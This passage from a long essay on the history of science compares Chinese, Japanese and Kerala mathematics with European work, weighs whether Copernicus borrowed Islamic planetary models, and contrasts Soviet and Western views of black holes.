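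The makers of the Shoushi li used this method to solve a fourth-degree equation, which they needed because they had no trigonometry. Gautama Siddhartha's translation of 718 had included an Indian table of sines, but Chinese astronomers did not adopt it. *Deciphering Seki Takakazu's "Juji Hatsumei" (Shoushi Hatsumei)* (Shinkai, 2026) sets out the rule they used instead, which Shen Kuo had published in 1088. For a bow-shaped piece of a circle with diameter d, height c and half-chord p, the rule makes half the arc equal to p + c²/d. This approximates a relationship that Greek and Indian mathematicians knew exactly. The calendar-makers also took π as 3, and the two errors partly cancel. For a half-arc of 45 du, about 44°, the calculated height is within 0.2 per cent of the correct fraction of the radius, but for 10° it is 8 per cent too small.

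### Reasons to believe an answer

Around 300 BC, Euclid began the *Elements* with definitions, common opinions (for example, that equals taken from equals leave equals) and postulates about lines and circles. He then deduced everything else from them. Lloyd, in *What was mathematics in the ancient world?*, links this style to a Greek preoccupation with certainty. Plato and Aristotle wanted conclusions more certain than the merely persuasive ones people heard in law courts and assemblies. But many Greek mathematicians worked without axioms. Hero of Alexandria, for instance, often measured figures in much the same way as the Egyptians and Babylonians.

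No Chinese mathematician used axioms before the Jesuits arrived. Lloyd finds that the main aim in China was to extend the subject by showing how its parts were connected. Liu Hui, who wrote a commentary on the *Nine Chapters* in AD 263, thought that all the branches of mathematics grew from one trunk. Two of the operations he looked for were equalising and homogenising, and he saw the same idea in adding fractions and in fangcheng, a method for solving simultaneous linear equations. To add 1/2 and 1/3, one makes the denominators equal, at 6, and adjusts the numerators to match, giving 3/6 and 2/6. In fangcheng, one makes the top numbers of two columns equal and adjusts the rest of each column to match.

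The historian Karine Chemla, who translated the *Nine Chapters* into French with Guo Shuchun, argues that Liu Hui's commentary contains proofs. In her view, Liu Hui proved that procedures always give the right answer, whereas Euclid mostly proved that statements are true.

Liu Hui's treatment of the pyramid is a good test of her view. Cutting a box with sides a, b and h in half along a diagonal gives two wedges, each of volume abh/2. Another cut divides one wedge into a pyramid with a rectangular base, the *yangma*, and a pyramid with a triangular base, the *bienao*. Liu Hui wanted to show that the yangma always has twice the volume of the bienao. He cut both solids at half their length, breadth and height. The yangma then contains one small box of volume abh/8 and two wedges of half that volume, while the bienao contains only two such wedges, so these parts are in the ratio 2 to 1. The rest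 consists of two small copies of each solid, which together make up a quarter of the original wedge. Repeating the cuts on the copies leaves a sixteenth, then a sixty-fourth, and so on. If the remainder vanishes, the yangma is two-thirds of the wedge, or abh/3.

Liu Hui had no explicit concept of a limit, and ended his argument by asking "how can there be any remainder?" Euclid also cut up pyramids, but then showed that the volume could be neither more nor less than the formula gave. This is stricter, because it does not assume that an endless process can finish. In 1900 Max Dehn proved that no finite number of cuts can turn a regular tetrahedron into a cube, so cutting a pyramid into finitely many pieces and rearranging them cannot by itself prove the formula for every pyramid. Both traditions therefore needed an argument that allowed for unlimited cutting.

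The same kind of series, in which each term is a quarter of the one before, appears elsewhere. Archimedes added 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 and so on to show that a segment of a parabola has four-thirds the area of the triangle inside it. In Kerala in about 1500, Nilakantha was working out the length of a short arc when he found that 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on adds up to 1/3.

Liu Hui's pyramid argument is a proof with one weak step, if a proof is an argument that shows why a result holds in every case, and Chemla's description then seems fair. He gave no proofs if a proof has to start from stated axioms. Qu attributes the Chinese interest in methods to the court, because most mathematicians trained as calendar-makers. Lloyd warns against carrying this explanation too far. One problem in the *Nine Chapters* gives 7 and 427/3064 as the number of labourers needed to dig a trench. Liu Hui remarked that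 the bienao, which he needed only for the argument, had no practical use.

### Seki and Bernoulli

Japanese mathematicians of the seventeenth century worked from Chinese books, so the relevant comparison here is with Europe. The most important of them, Seki Takakazu, studied the Shoushi li through a Chinese compendium of 1652. Shinkai reports that four of the passages Seki copied drew on comparisons between the Chinese and Islamic calendars, apparently without his knowing it. So foreign ideas could reach a scholar even in a largely closed country. But there is no known link between Europe and the two results that made Seki famous.

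In 1683 Seki wrote out what mathematicians now call determinants. If a + bx = 0 and c + dx = 0 have the same solution, eliminating x, as in fangcheng but with letters in place of numbers, leaves ad − bc = 0. The expression ad − bc is a determinant, and larger sets of equations have longer ones. In the grain problem, the determinant of the nine coefficients is 12. The 36 in 36z = 99 is three times this because the double multiplication brings in an extra factor of 3. Seki needed a general rule for removing unknowns from equations of higher degree. His first version failed for sets of five equations, but a later work with Takebe Katahiro and Takebe's brother gave a correct one. The German mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz described determinants for ordinary linear equations in a letter of 1693.

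The other result is a general formula for sums of powers. The sum of the first n squares is n³/3 + n²/2 + n/6, and the sum of the first n fourth powers is n⁵/5 + n⁴/2 + n³/3 − n/30. The coefficient of n in each such formula is a Bernoulli number. For the first four powers these are 1/2, 1/6, 0 and −1/30, and with enough of them one can write down the formula for any power. Seki's account came out in 1712 and Jakob Bernoulli's in 1713. Both men were dead by then, so neither could have copied the other's book, which makes this an unusually clear case of independent discovery.

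In 1722 Takebe found an infinite series for the square of an arc, about fifteen years before the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler did. He calculated one arc to many decimal places and worked out a pattern from the digits, while European mathematicians could derive such series with calculus. Shinkai thinks an interest in calendars led Seki and Takebe to work on π and arcs.

### Madhava's series

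Mathematicians in Kerala found series for the circle about three centuries before Takebe. Madhava, who founded their school, probably lived from about 1340 to 1425, and his series survive only in later books. The fullest account is the *Yuktibhasa*, which Jyesthadeva wrote in Malayalam in about 1530.

Earlier Indian mathematicians had approximated π by drawing polygons around a circle and repeatedly doubling the number of sides, which meant taking a square root each time. Madhava's series needs only division:

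π/4 = 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …

*Madhava's Pi-series in the modern context* (Harikrishna VJ, Rao and Bhat, 2026) sets out the proof in modern notation. The proof starts with a circle of radius 1 and centre O, and a straight line of length 1 that is tangent to the circle at one end. Seen from O, this line spans 45°, so it covers an arc of length π/4, an eighth of the circumference. The proof divides the line into n equal parts and joins each dividing point to O. These joining lines cut the arc into n small pieces.

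By Pythagoras's theorem, the dividing point at distance i/n along the line is √(1 + (i/n)²) from O. Similar triangles then show that the piece of arc next to it has a length of about

(1/n) × 1/(1 + (i/n)²).

One factor of √(1 + (i/n)²) arises because the joining line meets the straight line at a slant, and the other because the circle is closer to O than the straight line is.

The next step uses the expansion 1/(1 + x) = 1 − x + x² − x³ + …, with x = (i/n)². Adding up the pieces of arc then requires summing the squares, fourth powers and higher even powers of the numbers up to n. Jyesthadeva showed that, for large n, the sum of the kth powers is close to n^(k+1)/(k + 1), which is the first term in Seki's and Bernoulli's formulas. For squares, he started with n times the sum 1 + 2 + … + n, which is about n³/2. This product is about one and a half times the sum of the squares, so the sum of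 the squares is about n³/3. The squares therefore give the 1/3 in the series, the fourth powers give the 1/5, and so on.

Harikrishna VJ and colleagues had to fill some gaps in Jyesthadeva's calculation by proving that its short straight lines can stand in for pieces of arc and that the series converges. Jyesthadeva said to stop when the last term became small enough. The founders of European calculus left similar gaps.

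The series converges so slowly that it is almost useless for calculation. After n terms, the value of π is still off by about 1/n. To compensate, Kerala mathematicians added a correction in place of the terms they left out. Krishnachandran (2024), in *On Mādhava and his correction terms for the Mādhava-Leibniz series for π*, discusses three corrections that later writers attributed to Madhava. The table shows the effect of each after ten terms.

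| Amount added, with n = 10 | Value of π | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0418396 | −0.0998 |
| 4 × 1/(4n) | 3.1418396 | +0.00025 |
| 4 × n/(4n² + 1) | 3.1415902 | −0.0000024 |
| 4 × (n² + 1)/(4n³ + 5n) | 3.1415927 | +0.00000005 |

Without a correction, it would take about 19 million terms to match the last row.

Let F(n) be the exact correction needed to reach π/4 after n terms of the series. Correcting the sum after nine terms must give the same answer as correcting it after ten, so F(9) + F(10) = 1/19, or about 0.05263. The guess F(n) = 1/(4n) is close, giving 1/36 + 1/40 = 0.05278. Kerala authors calculated such errors and used them to improve the guess. Krishnachandran finds their surviving explanations too weak to convince a modern mathematician, and none survives for the third correction. The three corrections follow a pattern: 1/(4n), then 1/(4n + 1/n), then 1/(4n + 1/(n + 1/n)).

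### Was it calculus?

Newton and Leibniz developed European calculus in the later seventeenth century. It has rules for finding the rate of change of almost any formula (its derivative) and the area under its curve (its integral), and a theorem that each operation undoes the other.

Much of the Kerala work fits this description. Kerala mathematicians added up ever more and ever smaller pieces of arc, which a modern student would call integration, and found the surface area of a sphere by a similar argument. They obtained the series for the sine by repeated correction. They first treated the sine of a small angle as equal to the angle, and used this to estimate how far the sine falls short of the angle. Then they put the improved value back into the calculation and repeated the process, which gives θ − θ³/6 + θ⁵/120 − ….

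The Kerala astronomers also had derivatives of a kind. In their astronomy, a planet's position depends on an arcsine, the angle that has a given sine. To calculate the planet's speed, earlier Indian astronomers treated a small angle and its sine as equal. Ramasubramanian and Srinivas show that Nilakantha's *Tantrasangraha* gives the exact rate of change of the arcsine, which he credited elsewhere to his teacher Damodara. About a century later, Acyuta Pisarati found the rate of change of a ratio of two varying quantities.

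Ramasubramanian and Srinivas quote a more cautious view from Luke Hodgkin's history of mathematics. Hodgkin stresses that the Indian and Greek traditions had completely different aims. He regards it as a conjecture that some version of calculus lay behind the series, but accepts that the explanations in the *Yuktibhasa* could count as one.

Kerala mathematicians lacked a general theory. They gave separate arguments for quantities connected with circles, spheres and planetary motion. A reader of Newton or Leibniz, by contrast, could find the slope of a curve that nobody had studied before, or the area under it. So it seems best to say that the Kerala school found several central results of calculus and some of its methods, but not calculus as a general tool. Nilakantha also stated that a circle's diameter and circumference have no common measure, long before Johann Lambert gave the first European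 proof in 1761.

### Did Jesuits take the series to Europe?

Leibniz found the same series for π/4 in about 1675, more than two centuries after Madhava. Jesuit missionaries had worked in Kerala between those dates, and Almeida and Joseph argue in *Kerala Mathematics and Its Possible Transmission to Europe* that the missionaries could have brought the mathematics to Europe. The two historians point out that Kerala had the mathematics first, routes to Europe were open, the methods were similar, and the Jesuits had motives for collecting such knowledge, but acknowledge that they can only conjecture how the Jesuits might have obtained the manuscripts. *Indian Mathematics*, a page in the online MacTutor history archive, adds that the English mathematician John Wallis proved Pythagoras's theorem exactly as Bhaskara II had in twelfth-century India, but acknowledges that such parallels may be coincidences.

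Nobody has found a document that shows the transfer. According to The Wire's *Madhava and the uninfluential discovery of calculus*, a large research project examined Jesuit correspondence and reports and found that only the most superficial scientific knowledge passed to Europe. An interviewer in The Hindu cited the historian Ugo Baldini, who doubts that most missionaries could have understood the mathematics, since Jesuit schools taught the subject at an elementary level. The interviewee replied that the Jesuits' college in Rome had a very high standard and that a few missionaries had studied there.

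Missing documents are weak evidence, as the buried Babylonian tablets showed, so it helps to compare the mathematics itself. Harikrishna VJ and colleagues point out that Madhava's proof measures the length of an arc, while Leibniz's measures an area. They also regard the end corrections as distinguishing Madhava's work from later discoveries. This counts against borrowing, because the corrections make the series practical, and anyone who had studied a Kerala text would have had good reason to take them. Someone could still have passed on the series without the corrections, or just the idea that such a series existed. I think independent discovery is more likely than borrowing, but the case is less clear than Seki's.

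### Planets around the Sun

Kerala astronomers may also have anticipated Tycho Brahe. For Mercury and Venus, older Indian models applied the correction for each planet's uneven motion to the average position of the Sun. In about 1500 Nilakantha applied it to the planet itself, as astronomers already did for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Historians who have studied his other works conclude that he pictured all five planets going round the average position of the Sun, which went round the Earth. Tycho published much the same arrangement in 1588.

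Nilakantha was repairing a method of calculation, while Tycho knew Copernicus's system and wanted its advantages without a moving Earth. There is no known contact between them. Their models match less closely than the series do, because historians have had to piece Nilakantha's together from several texts, and it is debatable how far he meant it as a physical description. Kepler later used Tycho's observations to replace the circles with ellipses, but Kerala astronomers kept the circles.

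### Gaps and contradictions

The theorems that recurred often had different uses or different proofs.

| Result | Asia | Europe | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | China, about two thousand years ago | Borrel, 1560 | Rods in columns; letters on paper |
| Remainder theorem | Qin, 1247 | Gauss, 1801 | Calendars; the general theory of numbers |
| Determinants | Seki, 1683 | Leibniz, 1693 | Equations of higher degree; linear equations |
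| Bernoulli numbers | Seki, 1712 | Bernoulli, 1713 | Very little |
| Series for π/4 | Madhava, about 1400 | Leibniz, about 1675 | Length of an arc; area |

The gaps between traditions were sometimes large. Chinese mathematicians had no theory of conic sections, the curves made by slicing a cone. Greek geometers had studied these curves in detail, and Kepler could use their work when he needed an ellipse for the orbit of Mars. Greek mathematicians, in turn, had no negative numbers and no general method for solving simultaneous equations.

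Outright contradictions are much harder to find. A Chinese mathematician could have solved 4x + 20 = 4, which Diophantus thought made no sense, but the two would have been answering different questions. No whole number greater than one solves the equation, and Lloyd explains that in Greek arithmetic only those were normally counted as numbers.

Indian mathematicians made mistakes, but they disagreed with one another about them. Brahmagupta held that zero divided by zero is zero. Five centuries later, Bhaskara II held that multiplying a quantity by zero and then dividing by zero leaves it unchanged. Modern mathematicians leave division by zero undefined. Aryabhata's rule for the volume of a sphere multiplied the area of its central circle by the square root of that area, which gives a result about a third too large. Bhaskara II divided the sphere into thin pyramids that met at the centre and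 reached the correct formula, which Archimedes had already found.

The most important conflict in geometry arose within Europe. Euclid's fifth postulate is roughly that two lines which are not parallel must meet, and for centuries mathematicians tried to prove it from the other postulates. In the nineteenth century, some replaced it and found consistent geometries in which the angles of a triangle do not add up to 180°. Having the postulate written down made it much easier to ask what would happen without it, so the Greek habit of stating axioms eventually led to new mathematics. Einstein later used geometry of this kind in his theory of gravity, which corrected Newton's.

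## Did Copernicus borrow from Islamic astronomers or find the same models again?

Islamic and European scholars both learned geometry from Euclid and astronomy from Ptolemy. Much of this learning reached Europe in Arabic. *Where Did Copernicus Obtain the Tools to Build His Heliocentric Model?* (Krisciunas and Bistué, 2017) describes how Gerard of Cremona translated Ptolemy's main book, the *Almagest*, from Arabic into Latin in Toledo in about 1175. In the fifteenth century Georg Peurbach and Johannes Regiomontanus used Gerard's translation to write a summary that spread Greek astronomy through Europe.

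Copernicus certainly owed something to Arabic scholarship. In *De revolutionibus*, his 1543 book arguing that the Earth moves, he named five Islamic authors, none of them later than about 1200. Historians dispute whether he also used later work. In the 1950s E. S. Kennedy, a mathematician in Beirut, was browsing through a book by Ibn al-Shatir, the timekeeper of a mosque in fourteenth-century Damascus, when he found planetary models that historians had credited to Copernicus.

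### The equant

In Ptolemy's system, the centre of a planet's epicycle travels along a large circle, and the Earth lies a little to one side of that circle's centre. The motion is steady only as seen from the equant, a point equally far from the centre on the other side. If the large circle for Mars has a radius of 60 units, the Earth and the equant are each 6 units from its centre.

The equant improved Ptolemy's predictions, but it was hard to accept as physics. Most astronomers thought that solid spheres carried the planets, and that each sphere turned at a constant speed about its own centre. But to look steady from the equant, the sphere that carries Mars would have to turn about 10 per cent slower than average when the epicycle is farthest from the Earth, and about 10 per cent faster when it is nearest.

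Ibn al-Haytham attacked such devices in the eleventh century. Ragep's *Copernicus and His Islamic Predecessors* reports that later astronomers listed sixteen violations of physical principle in Ptolemy's models. Six were of the equant type, nine concerned the planets' motion north and south, and one concerned the Moon's epicycle.

### Three ways to remove it

The Persian astronomer Nasir al-Din al-Tusi found a way to make a straight line out of circles, which historians call the Tusi couple. A small circle of radius r rolls inside a circle of radius 2r. When its centre has gone round through an angle θ, the centre is at (r cos θ, r sin θ). The small circle has half the circumference of the large one, so it turns through 2θ in the opposite direction relative to the line that joins the two centres. Relative to a fixed direction, it has therefore turned through −θ. A point on its rim that started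 on the right is now at (r cos θ, −r sin θ) from the small circle's centre. Adding the two positions gives

(2r cos θ, 0).

The point slides back and forth along a diameter of the large circle, although both circles turn steadily. Al-Tusi had the large circle carry the small one instead of letting it roll, because he wanted to build the device from solid spheres.

The couple can replace the equant. Let R be the radius of Ptolemy's large circle, e the distance from its centre to the equant, and α the steadily growing angle of the epicycle's centre as seen from the equant. The distance from the equant to the epicycle's centre is then very nearly R − e cos α. Al-Tusi centred a circle on the equant, so that it turned steadily about its own centre, and used a couple to move the epicycle in and out by e cos α.

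His colleague Mu'ayyad al-Din al-Urdi used an extra small circle instead. Measured from the Earth, with the x-axis pointing to the far side of the orbit, al-Tusi's arrangement puts the epicycle's centre at

x = R cos α + 3e/2 − (e/2) cos 2α
y = R sin α − (e/2) sin 2α.

These equations also describe al-Urdi's model, in which a circle of radius R, centred 3e/2 from the Earth, carries a small circle of radius e/2 that turns through 2α. Ibn al-Shatir went further and centred the large circle on the Earth. He replaced the fixed distance 3e/2 with another small circle of that radius, which turns backwards just fast enough that its radius always points the same way.

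The table compares these arrangements with Ptolemy's for Mars. It gives the direction and distance of the epicycle's centre from the Earth.

| Angle from the equant | Ptolemy: direction, distance | Replacements: direction, distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0°, 66.0 | 0°, 66.0 |
| 45° | 37.46°, 64.7 | 37.48°, 64.8 |
| 90° | 78.63°, 60.9 | 78.69°, 61.2 |
| 135° | 126.32°, 56.3 | 126.35°, 56.4 |
| 180° | 180°, 54.0 | 180°, 54.0 |

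The directions differ by less than 0.06°. The calculated position of Mars can be off by about a third of a degree when the planet is close to the Earth, because small differences in distance then have a larger effect.

These solutions took years to develop. Ragep (2022), in *Islamic Astronomy and Copernicus*, dates al-Tusi's first announcement to 1235, when he told a patron that he had an elegant solution but that a short treatise was not the right place to present it. He first described the couple in 1245, and completed a version for motion on the surface of a sphere in 1261. By then he had to admit that he still had no model for Mercury, although he had claimed to have one in 1235.

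### The matching models

Ptolemy's theory of the Moon had a different fault. Ptolemy brought the epicycle closer to the Earth at half moon so that the Moon could stray about 7⅔° from its average position, instead of the 5° at new and full moon. On a scale where the Moon's average distance at new and full moon is 60, it could then come as close as 34, so it should sometimes have looked nearly twice as wide as at its farthest.

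Ibn al-Shatir and Copernicus both kept the epicycle at a fixed distance and added a second one to it. The second epicycle turns so that it subtracts from the effect of the first at new and full moon and adds to it at half moon. The difference between their radii must therefore be about 60 × sin 5° = 5.2, and the sum about 60 × sin 7⅔° = 8.0, which makes the radii 6.6 and 1.4. The Moon's distance varies only from 52 to 68. Krisciunas and Bistué call the two men's models mathematically identical. The Moon goes round the Earth in both men's systems, so Copernicus did not need to alter the model to fit a moving Earth.

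The planetary models match too. Noel Swerdlow and Otto Neugebauer, whose 1984 study Ragep quotes, found that Copernicus used Ibn al-Shatir's arrangement in the *Commentariolus*, an early sketch of his system. He used al-Urdi's for the outer planets in *De revolutionibus*. They concluded that the question was "not whether, but when, where, and in what form" Copernicus had learned of the Islamic models.

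This match in arrangement is better evidence of borrowing than a match in predictions. Anyone who wanted to keep Ptolemy's predictions had to get nearly the same positions, but could do so with a Tusi couple, one small circle or two. However, someone experimenting alone might also have tried more than one arrangement.

Mercury has the most complicated model. Nikfahm-Khubravan and Ragep (2019) found that the version in *De revolutionibus* has virtually the same geometry as Ibn al-Shatir's. The earlier version in the *Commentariolus* is different and in many ways does not work. They think Copernicus had Ibn al-Shatir's model from the start but altered it to avoid off-centre circles. Someone working alone might also have produced a poor model and then a good one thirty years later. But al-Tusi's failure with Mercury suggests that the good model was not an obvious next step.

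Swerdlow also argued that Copernicus had copied his Mercury model without understanding it. In Ptolemy's theory, the planet's orbit looks largest from the Earth at 120° on either side of a reference line, but the *Commentariolus* describes its size only at 0° and 90°. Viktor Blåsjö, a historian of mathematics and the main critic of the case for borrowing, pointed out that the radius in the model is R − e cos 2α, which is smallest at 0° and largest at 90°, so those are the natural values to give in a short description. Blåsjö's *Reply to Nikfahm-Khubravan & Ragep on Copernicus* quotes his opponents' admission that Swerdlow had misread the passage. They still think that Copernicus copied the model, and Blåsjö agrees that correcting one misreading does not settle the matter.

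### Letters on a diagram

Copernicus also used the Tusi couple, named after al-Tusi, who like al-Urdi worked at the Maragha observatory in Persia. In 1973 the historian Willy Hartner argued that he must have borrowed it, because the letters on Copernicus's diagram follow the usual Arabic order. Blåsjö (2018), in *A rebuttal of recent arguments for Maragha influence on Copernicus*, explains this more simply, saying that Copernicus lettered the points alphabetically in the order they come up in his proof, as Euclid did.

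Peter Barker and Tofigh Heidarzadeh replied that there was no fixed convention, because three later European diagrams of the couple have their letters in three different orders. But a convention can be common without being universal. Since a diagram that follows a common convention needs no special explanation, the lettering is weak evidence of borrowing.

A sentence that Copernicus deleted from his manuscript is equally ambiguous. In it, he wrote that "some people" call this the motion along the width of a circle. Ragep and others take these people to be earlier users of the couple. Blåsjö thinks Copernicus meant the back-and-forth motion itself, which anyone can get by following the shadow of a point on a turning wheel. The manuscript's next sentence describes the motion in terms of arcs and chords, which fits Blåsjö's reading well.

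### Routes to Italy

Copernicus studied in Italy around 1500, and historians have looked for ways the models could have reached him there. A Greek manuscript from about 1300, now in the Vatican, contains the Tusi couple and al-Tusi's model of the Moon. Ragep attributes the text to the Byzantine scholar George Chioniades. He was able to identify al-Tusi's early Persian work as Chioniades's source because it differs from al-Tusi's later Arabic book and contains at least one significant error. Ragep also places the manuscript in the Vatican Library when Copernicus was in Rome. Copernicus could have learned about the couple from the manuscript, but not about Ibn al-Shatir's models, because Ibn al-Shatir was born in about 1305.

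A better candidate for those is Moses Galeano, a Jewish scholar from Constantinople and Crete who knew Ibn al-Shatir's work. He visited the area around Venice at about the time Copernicus was studying medicine in nearby Padua. Morrison's *Merchants of Knowledge* (2025) places such scholars in a network of Jewish families who traded in wine, skins, wool and manuscripts between Crete, Venice and the Ottoman Empire. Jewish teachers of philosophy were in demand around Venice, and Christians there were also interested in Hebrew and even Arabic sources.

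Ideas moved in both directions. Bowdoin College's *Intellectual Exchange* (2025), an article about the book, reports Morrison's view that Ottoman rulers also benefited greatly from European ideas. After visiting Venice, one scholar wrote a Turkish book on drugs that included calculations from Latin medicine new to readers of Islamic languages.

Morrison concludes that building blocks of Copernicus's theories reached Europe through these scholars, but acknowledges that none of them named Copernicus as a contact. This route makes borrowing much more plausible than it would be if the only copies had stayed in Damascus, though it does not show that Copernicus met Galeano or saw notes of what he knew.

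### The case for rediscovery

In a 2014 paper, reproduced in the slides for *Did Copernicus steal ideas from Islamic astronomers?* (Blåsjö, 2023), Blåsjö writes that Copernicus and his Islamic predecessors had the same starting point, goal and techniques. Plato and Aristotle had both taught that the heavens move uniformly in circles, and Ptolemy had endorsed the principle while apparently breaking it. A careful reader of Ptolemy could therefore object to the equant without help from an Islamic author. The lunar model supports this argument, since anyone who added a second epicycle and used Ptolemy's two angles would have arrived at about the same radii.

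Ragep replies that he has found no European criticism of the equant before Copernicus, whereas astronomers in the Islamic world had been arguing about it for some five hundred years. He thinks it implausible that Copernicus alone repeated both the criticism and the solutions in about thirty years. Europeans did know the work of al-Bitruji, a twelfth-century astronomer in Spain whose book Michael Scot translated into Latin in 1217. But al-Bitruji rejected epicycles and off-centre circles, which Copernicus kept using.

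It is hard to judge how long such work should take. Al-Tusi needed ten years to get from his announcement to the couple, and he had a long tradition of criticism to draw on. Copernicus had about thirty years between his two books, though the first already contained most of the matching models.

Other people in Europe may have thought of the couple themselves. Girolamo Cardano, writing in 1570, credited it to the mathematician Lodovico Ferrari, and a commentator of 1617 credited it to Copernicus. Two of Copernicus's Italian contemporaries, Giovanni Battista Amico and Girolamo Fracastoro, also used it. The historian Mario di Bono noticed that, of all the models Copernicus may have taken from Arabic sources, only the couple appears in the work of other Western astronomers of the time. This is harder to explain if the models circulated widely in Italy than if Copernicus learned of them in a few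 conversations.

Two ideas can also seem more alike than they are. In the fourteenth century, the French scholar Nicole Oresme wrote that several circular motions could keep a planet moving forever in a straight line. Ragep thinks Oresme had a garbled version of the Tusi couple. Blåsjö thinks he had a much simpler idea, in which an epicycle turns by whatever amount cancels the planet's motion up or down. Oresme mentioned the objection that this could not happen if the circular motions were regular, but in the Tusi couple they are regular.

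Blåsjö also asks why Copernicus, who cited obscure Greeks to support his ideas, cited Islamic authors only for their observations. Ragep believes Europeans knew they had much to learn from Islamic astronomers. Blåsjö responds by listing seventeenth-century writers, mostly English, who dismissed Arabic science as a copy of the Greek. They wrote more than a century after Copernicus was in Padua, so their views are weak evidence of what people there thought in his time.

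Most specialists believe that Copernicus borrowed. A recent handbook that Blåsjö reproduces calls this the main consensus, but supporters disagree about what he did with the models. Borrowing seems more likely than rediscovery, because several distinctive arrangements from the Islamic models turned up in Europe, and someone who knew of them was in the right region at the right time. By contrast, the distinctive end corrections in Madhava's series never turned up in Europe. Still, nobody has found a text from which Copernicus took the models.

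### One discovery or two

If Copernicus borrowed the models, they were discovered once and then spread to Europe, which is almost no evidence about whether separate sciences converge. If he found them himself, the convergence is real but narrow, because he and the Islamic astronomers used the same textbook and geometry and held the same belief about how the heavens must move.

That belief created the problem they were solving. Chinese astronomers, including those who had Muslim colleagues at the Yuan court, calculated without circles and had no equant to remove. The belief was also false. Planets change speed as they move along ellipses, with the Sun at one of two points called foci. Seen from the other focus, which is empty, a planet's motion looks almost steady, so Ptolemy's equant was close to the truth. So even if Copernicus and the Islamic astronomers found the same replacement independently,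 that would show only that people with the same mistaken principle can find the same way to satisfy it.

### The moving Earth

The most important part of Copernicus's system, the Earth's orbit around the Sun, has no Islamic counterpart. Guessoum stresses in *Copernicus and Ibn al-Shatir* that Ibn al-Shatir, like all Muslim astronomers, kept the Earth at the centre. If Copernicus did copy the models, he and Ibn al-Shatir used nearly the same mathematics to describe physically different systems.

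Islamic astronomers discussed whether the Earth might spin. Al-Tusi argued that observation could not rule this out, because the air might turn with the Earth, and he supported the idea with a comparison to comets. Copernicus used a very similar argument. In the fifteenth century Ali Qushji, who worked at the Samarkand observatory, went further and claimed that nothing false follows from assuming the Earth rotates. But a spinning Earth can still be at the centre of the universe, and Ragep credits Copernicus with the first fully developed system in which the Earth goes round the Sun.

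Ragep and Swerdlow disagree about how Copernicus arrived at a Sun-centred system. Ragep thinks Ibn al-Shatir's models made the change easier, because the Earth was already the true centre of the planets' average motion in them. Swerdlow thinks Copernicus started from a theorem in Regiomontanus's summary of Ptolemy's Almagest, which turns an epicycle into a moving off-centre circle. Qushji had proved the same theorem, with a strikingly similar diagram.

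In Swerdlow's reconstruction, the theorem leads first to the arrangement that Tycho Brahe later published, with the Earth at rest. In that arrangement, Mars at its closest is about half as far from the Earth as the Sun is, so its sphere cuts through the Sun's. Copernicus believed in solid spheres and could not allow this, so he moved the Earth. Tycho could keep the Earth at rest because he gave up solid spheres.

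## Did Soviet physicists reach different physics?

Soviet and Western physicists shared far more recent work than Copernicus and Ibn al-Shatir, who both worked from a book more than a thousand years old. Many leading Soviet physicists had studied or worked in western Europe before the mid-1930s, and they taught their students the same relativity and quantum mechanics that students learned in Cambridge or Princeton. The Soviet case can therefore show how far two groups within a mature science diverge when they stop talking freely, but not what a separate physics would look like.

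### Schools and barriers

Gor'kov (2011), in *Developing BCS ideas in the former Soviet Union*, describes the isolation of Soviet physicists after the Second World War. The authorities limited subscriptions to Western journals, partly to save foreign currency, and new issues of the American *Physical Review* arrived late. American trade restrictions made modern equipment hard to get. Gor'kov thinks the isolation caused needless duplication but also made Soviet science more original.

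Soviet scientists also found it difficult to travel abroad. *The quest for collapsed/frozen stars in single-line spectroscopic binary systems* (2014) repeats a Soviet joke about the first, second and third "cosmic velocities", the speeds a rocket needs to orbit the Earth, leave it, and leave the solar system. In the joke, a scientist needed the first to visit eastern Europe, the second for western Europe and the third for the United States.

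Soviet physicists belonged to schools, each with a leader and a style. To join Lev Landau's, a student had to pass the "theoretical minimum", a set of exams that covered much of what became Landau and Evgeny Lifshitz's ten-volume textbook. Gor'kov, a member of the school, remembers broad interests, a no-nonsense attitude and an easy command of mathematics. Nikolai Bogolyubov's group was more mathematical than Landau's. Leonid Mandelstam taught his students in Moscow to look for the same kinds of oscillation in radio, optics and mechanics. In 1928 he and Grigory Landsberg found that a crystal changes the colour of a small part of the light it scatters. C. V. Raman found the same effect in liquids in Calcutta in the same month. Yakov Zel'dovich, who had helped design Soviet nuclear weapons, turned to astrophysics in the early 1960s and built a group in Moscow.

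### Frozen stars and collapsed stars

When a massive star runs out of fuel, it can collapse under its own gravity. In 1939 Robert Oppenheimer and Hartland Snyder used Einstein's theory to calculate that no light can escape from a star of mass M once it has shrunk inside its Schwarzschild radius, r_s = 2GM/c². For a star ten times as heavy as the Sun, this radius is about 29.5 kilometres.

In the 1960s Zel'dovich and his colleague Igor Novikov called black holes frozen stars, while John Wheeler at Princeton and Roger Penrose in Britain called them collapsed stars. According to *The black hole fifty years after* (2018), the Soviet name fits what a distant observer sees, and the Western name fits what happens to the star itself.

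The same solution gives both pictures. Suppose the star's surface has fallen freely from far away, and let x be its radius divided by r_s. As x changes by a small amount dx, the time that passes on a clock riding the surface is

dτ = −(r_s/c) √x dx.

A distant observer receives the light from the beginning and the end of this step at times that differ by

dt = −(r_s/c) x dx / (√x − 1).

The first expression behaves normally at x = 1. In the second, the denominator goes to zero there, and adding up the steps gives an infinite time. The table applies both expressions to a star of ten solar masses, starting when its surface is at 2r_s.

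| Radius of surface | Time on the surface | Time when light arrives far away | Wavelength stretched by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 r_s | 0.110 ms | 0.7 ms | 21 times |
| 1.01 r_s | 0.119 ms | 1.2 ms | 200 times |
| 1.001 r_s | 0.120 ms | 1.6 ms | 2,000 times |
| 1.000001 r_s | 0.120 ms | 3.0 ms | 2 million times |
| r_s | 0.120 ms | never | – |
| 0 | 0.186 ms | never | – |

The distant observer never sees the surface reach r_s, but the light becomes so stretched and faint that the star goes dark within milliseconds.

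The American physicist Kip Thorne, a student of Wheeler's who often visited Zel'dovich's group, thought the choice of picture had affected the research. *Reader's Guide for Black Holes and Time Warps* (Weinberg, 2025) summarises Thorne's discussion of how the names for phenomena influence how people think about them. *John Wheeler Between Cold Matter and Frozen Stars* (Furlan, 2021) reports that Thorne wrote of a "mental block" that kept Wheeler and others from accepting and developing Oppenheimer and Snyder's result. It was hard to make sense of a collapse that took a fraction of a second by one clock and forever by another. Furlan adds that focusing on the shrinking star distracted physicists from the geometry of the space around it. A frozen surface also suggests that nothing more will happen, which gives little reason to ask whether the object can spin, vibrate or give up energy.

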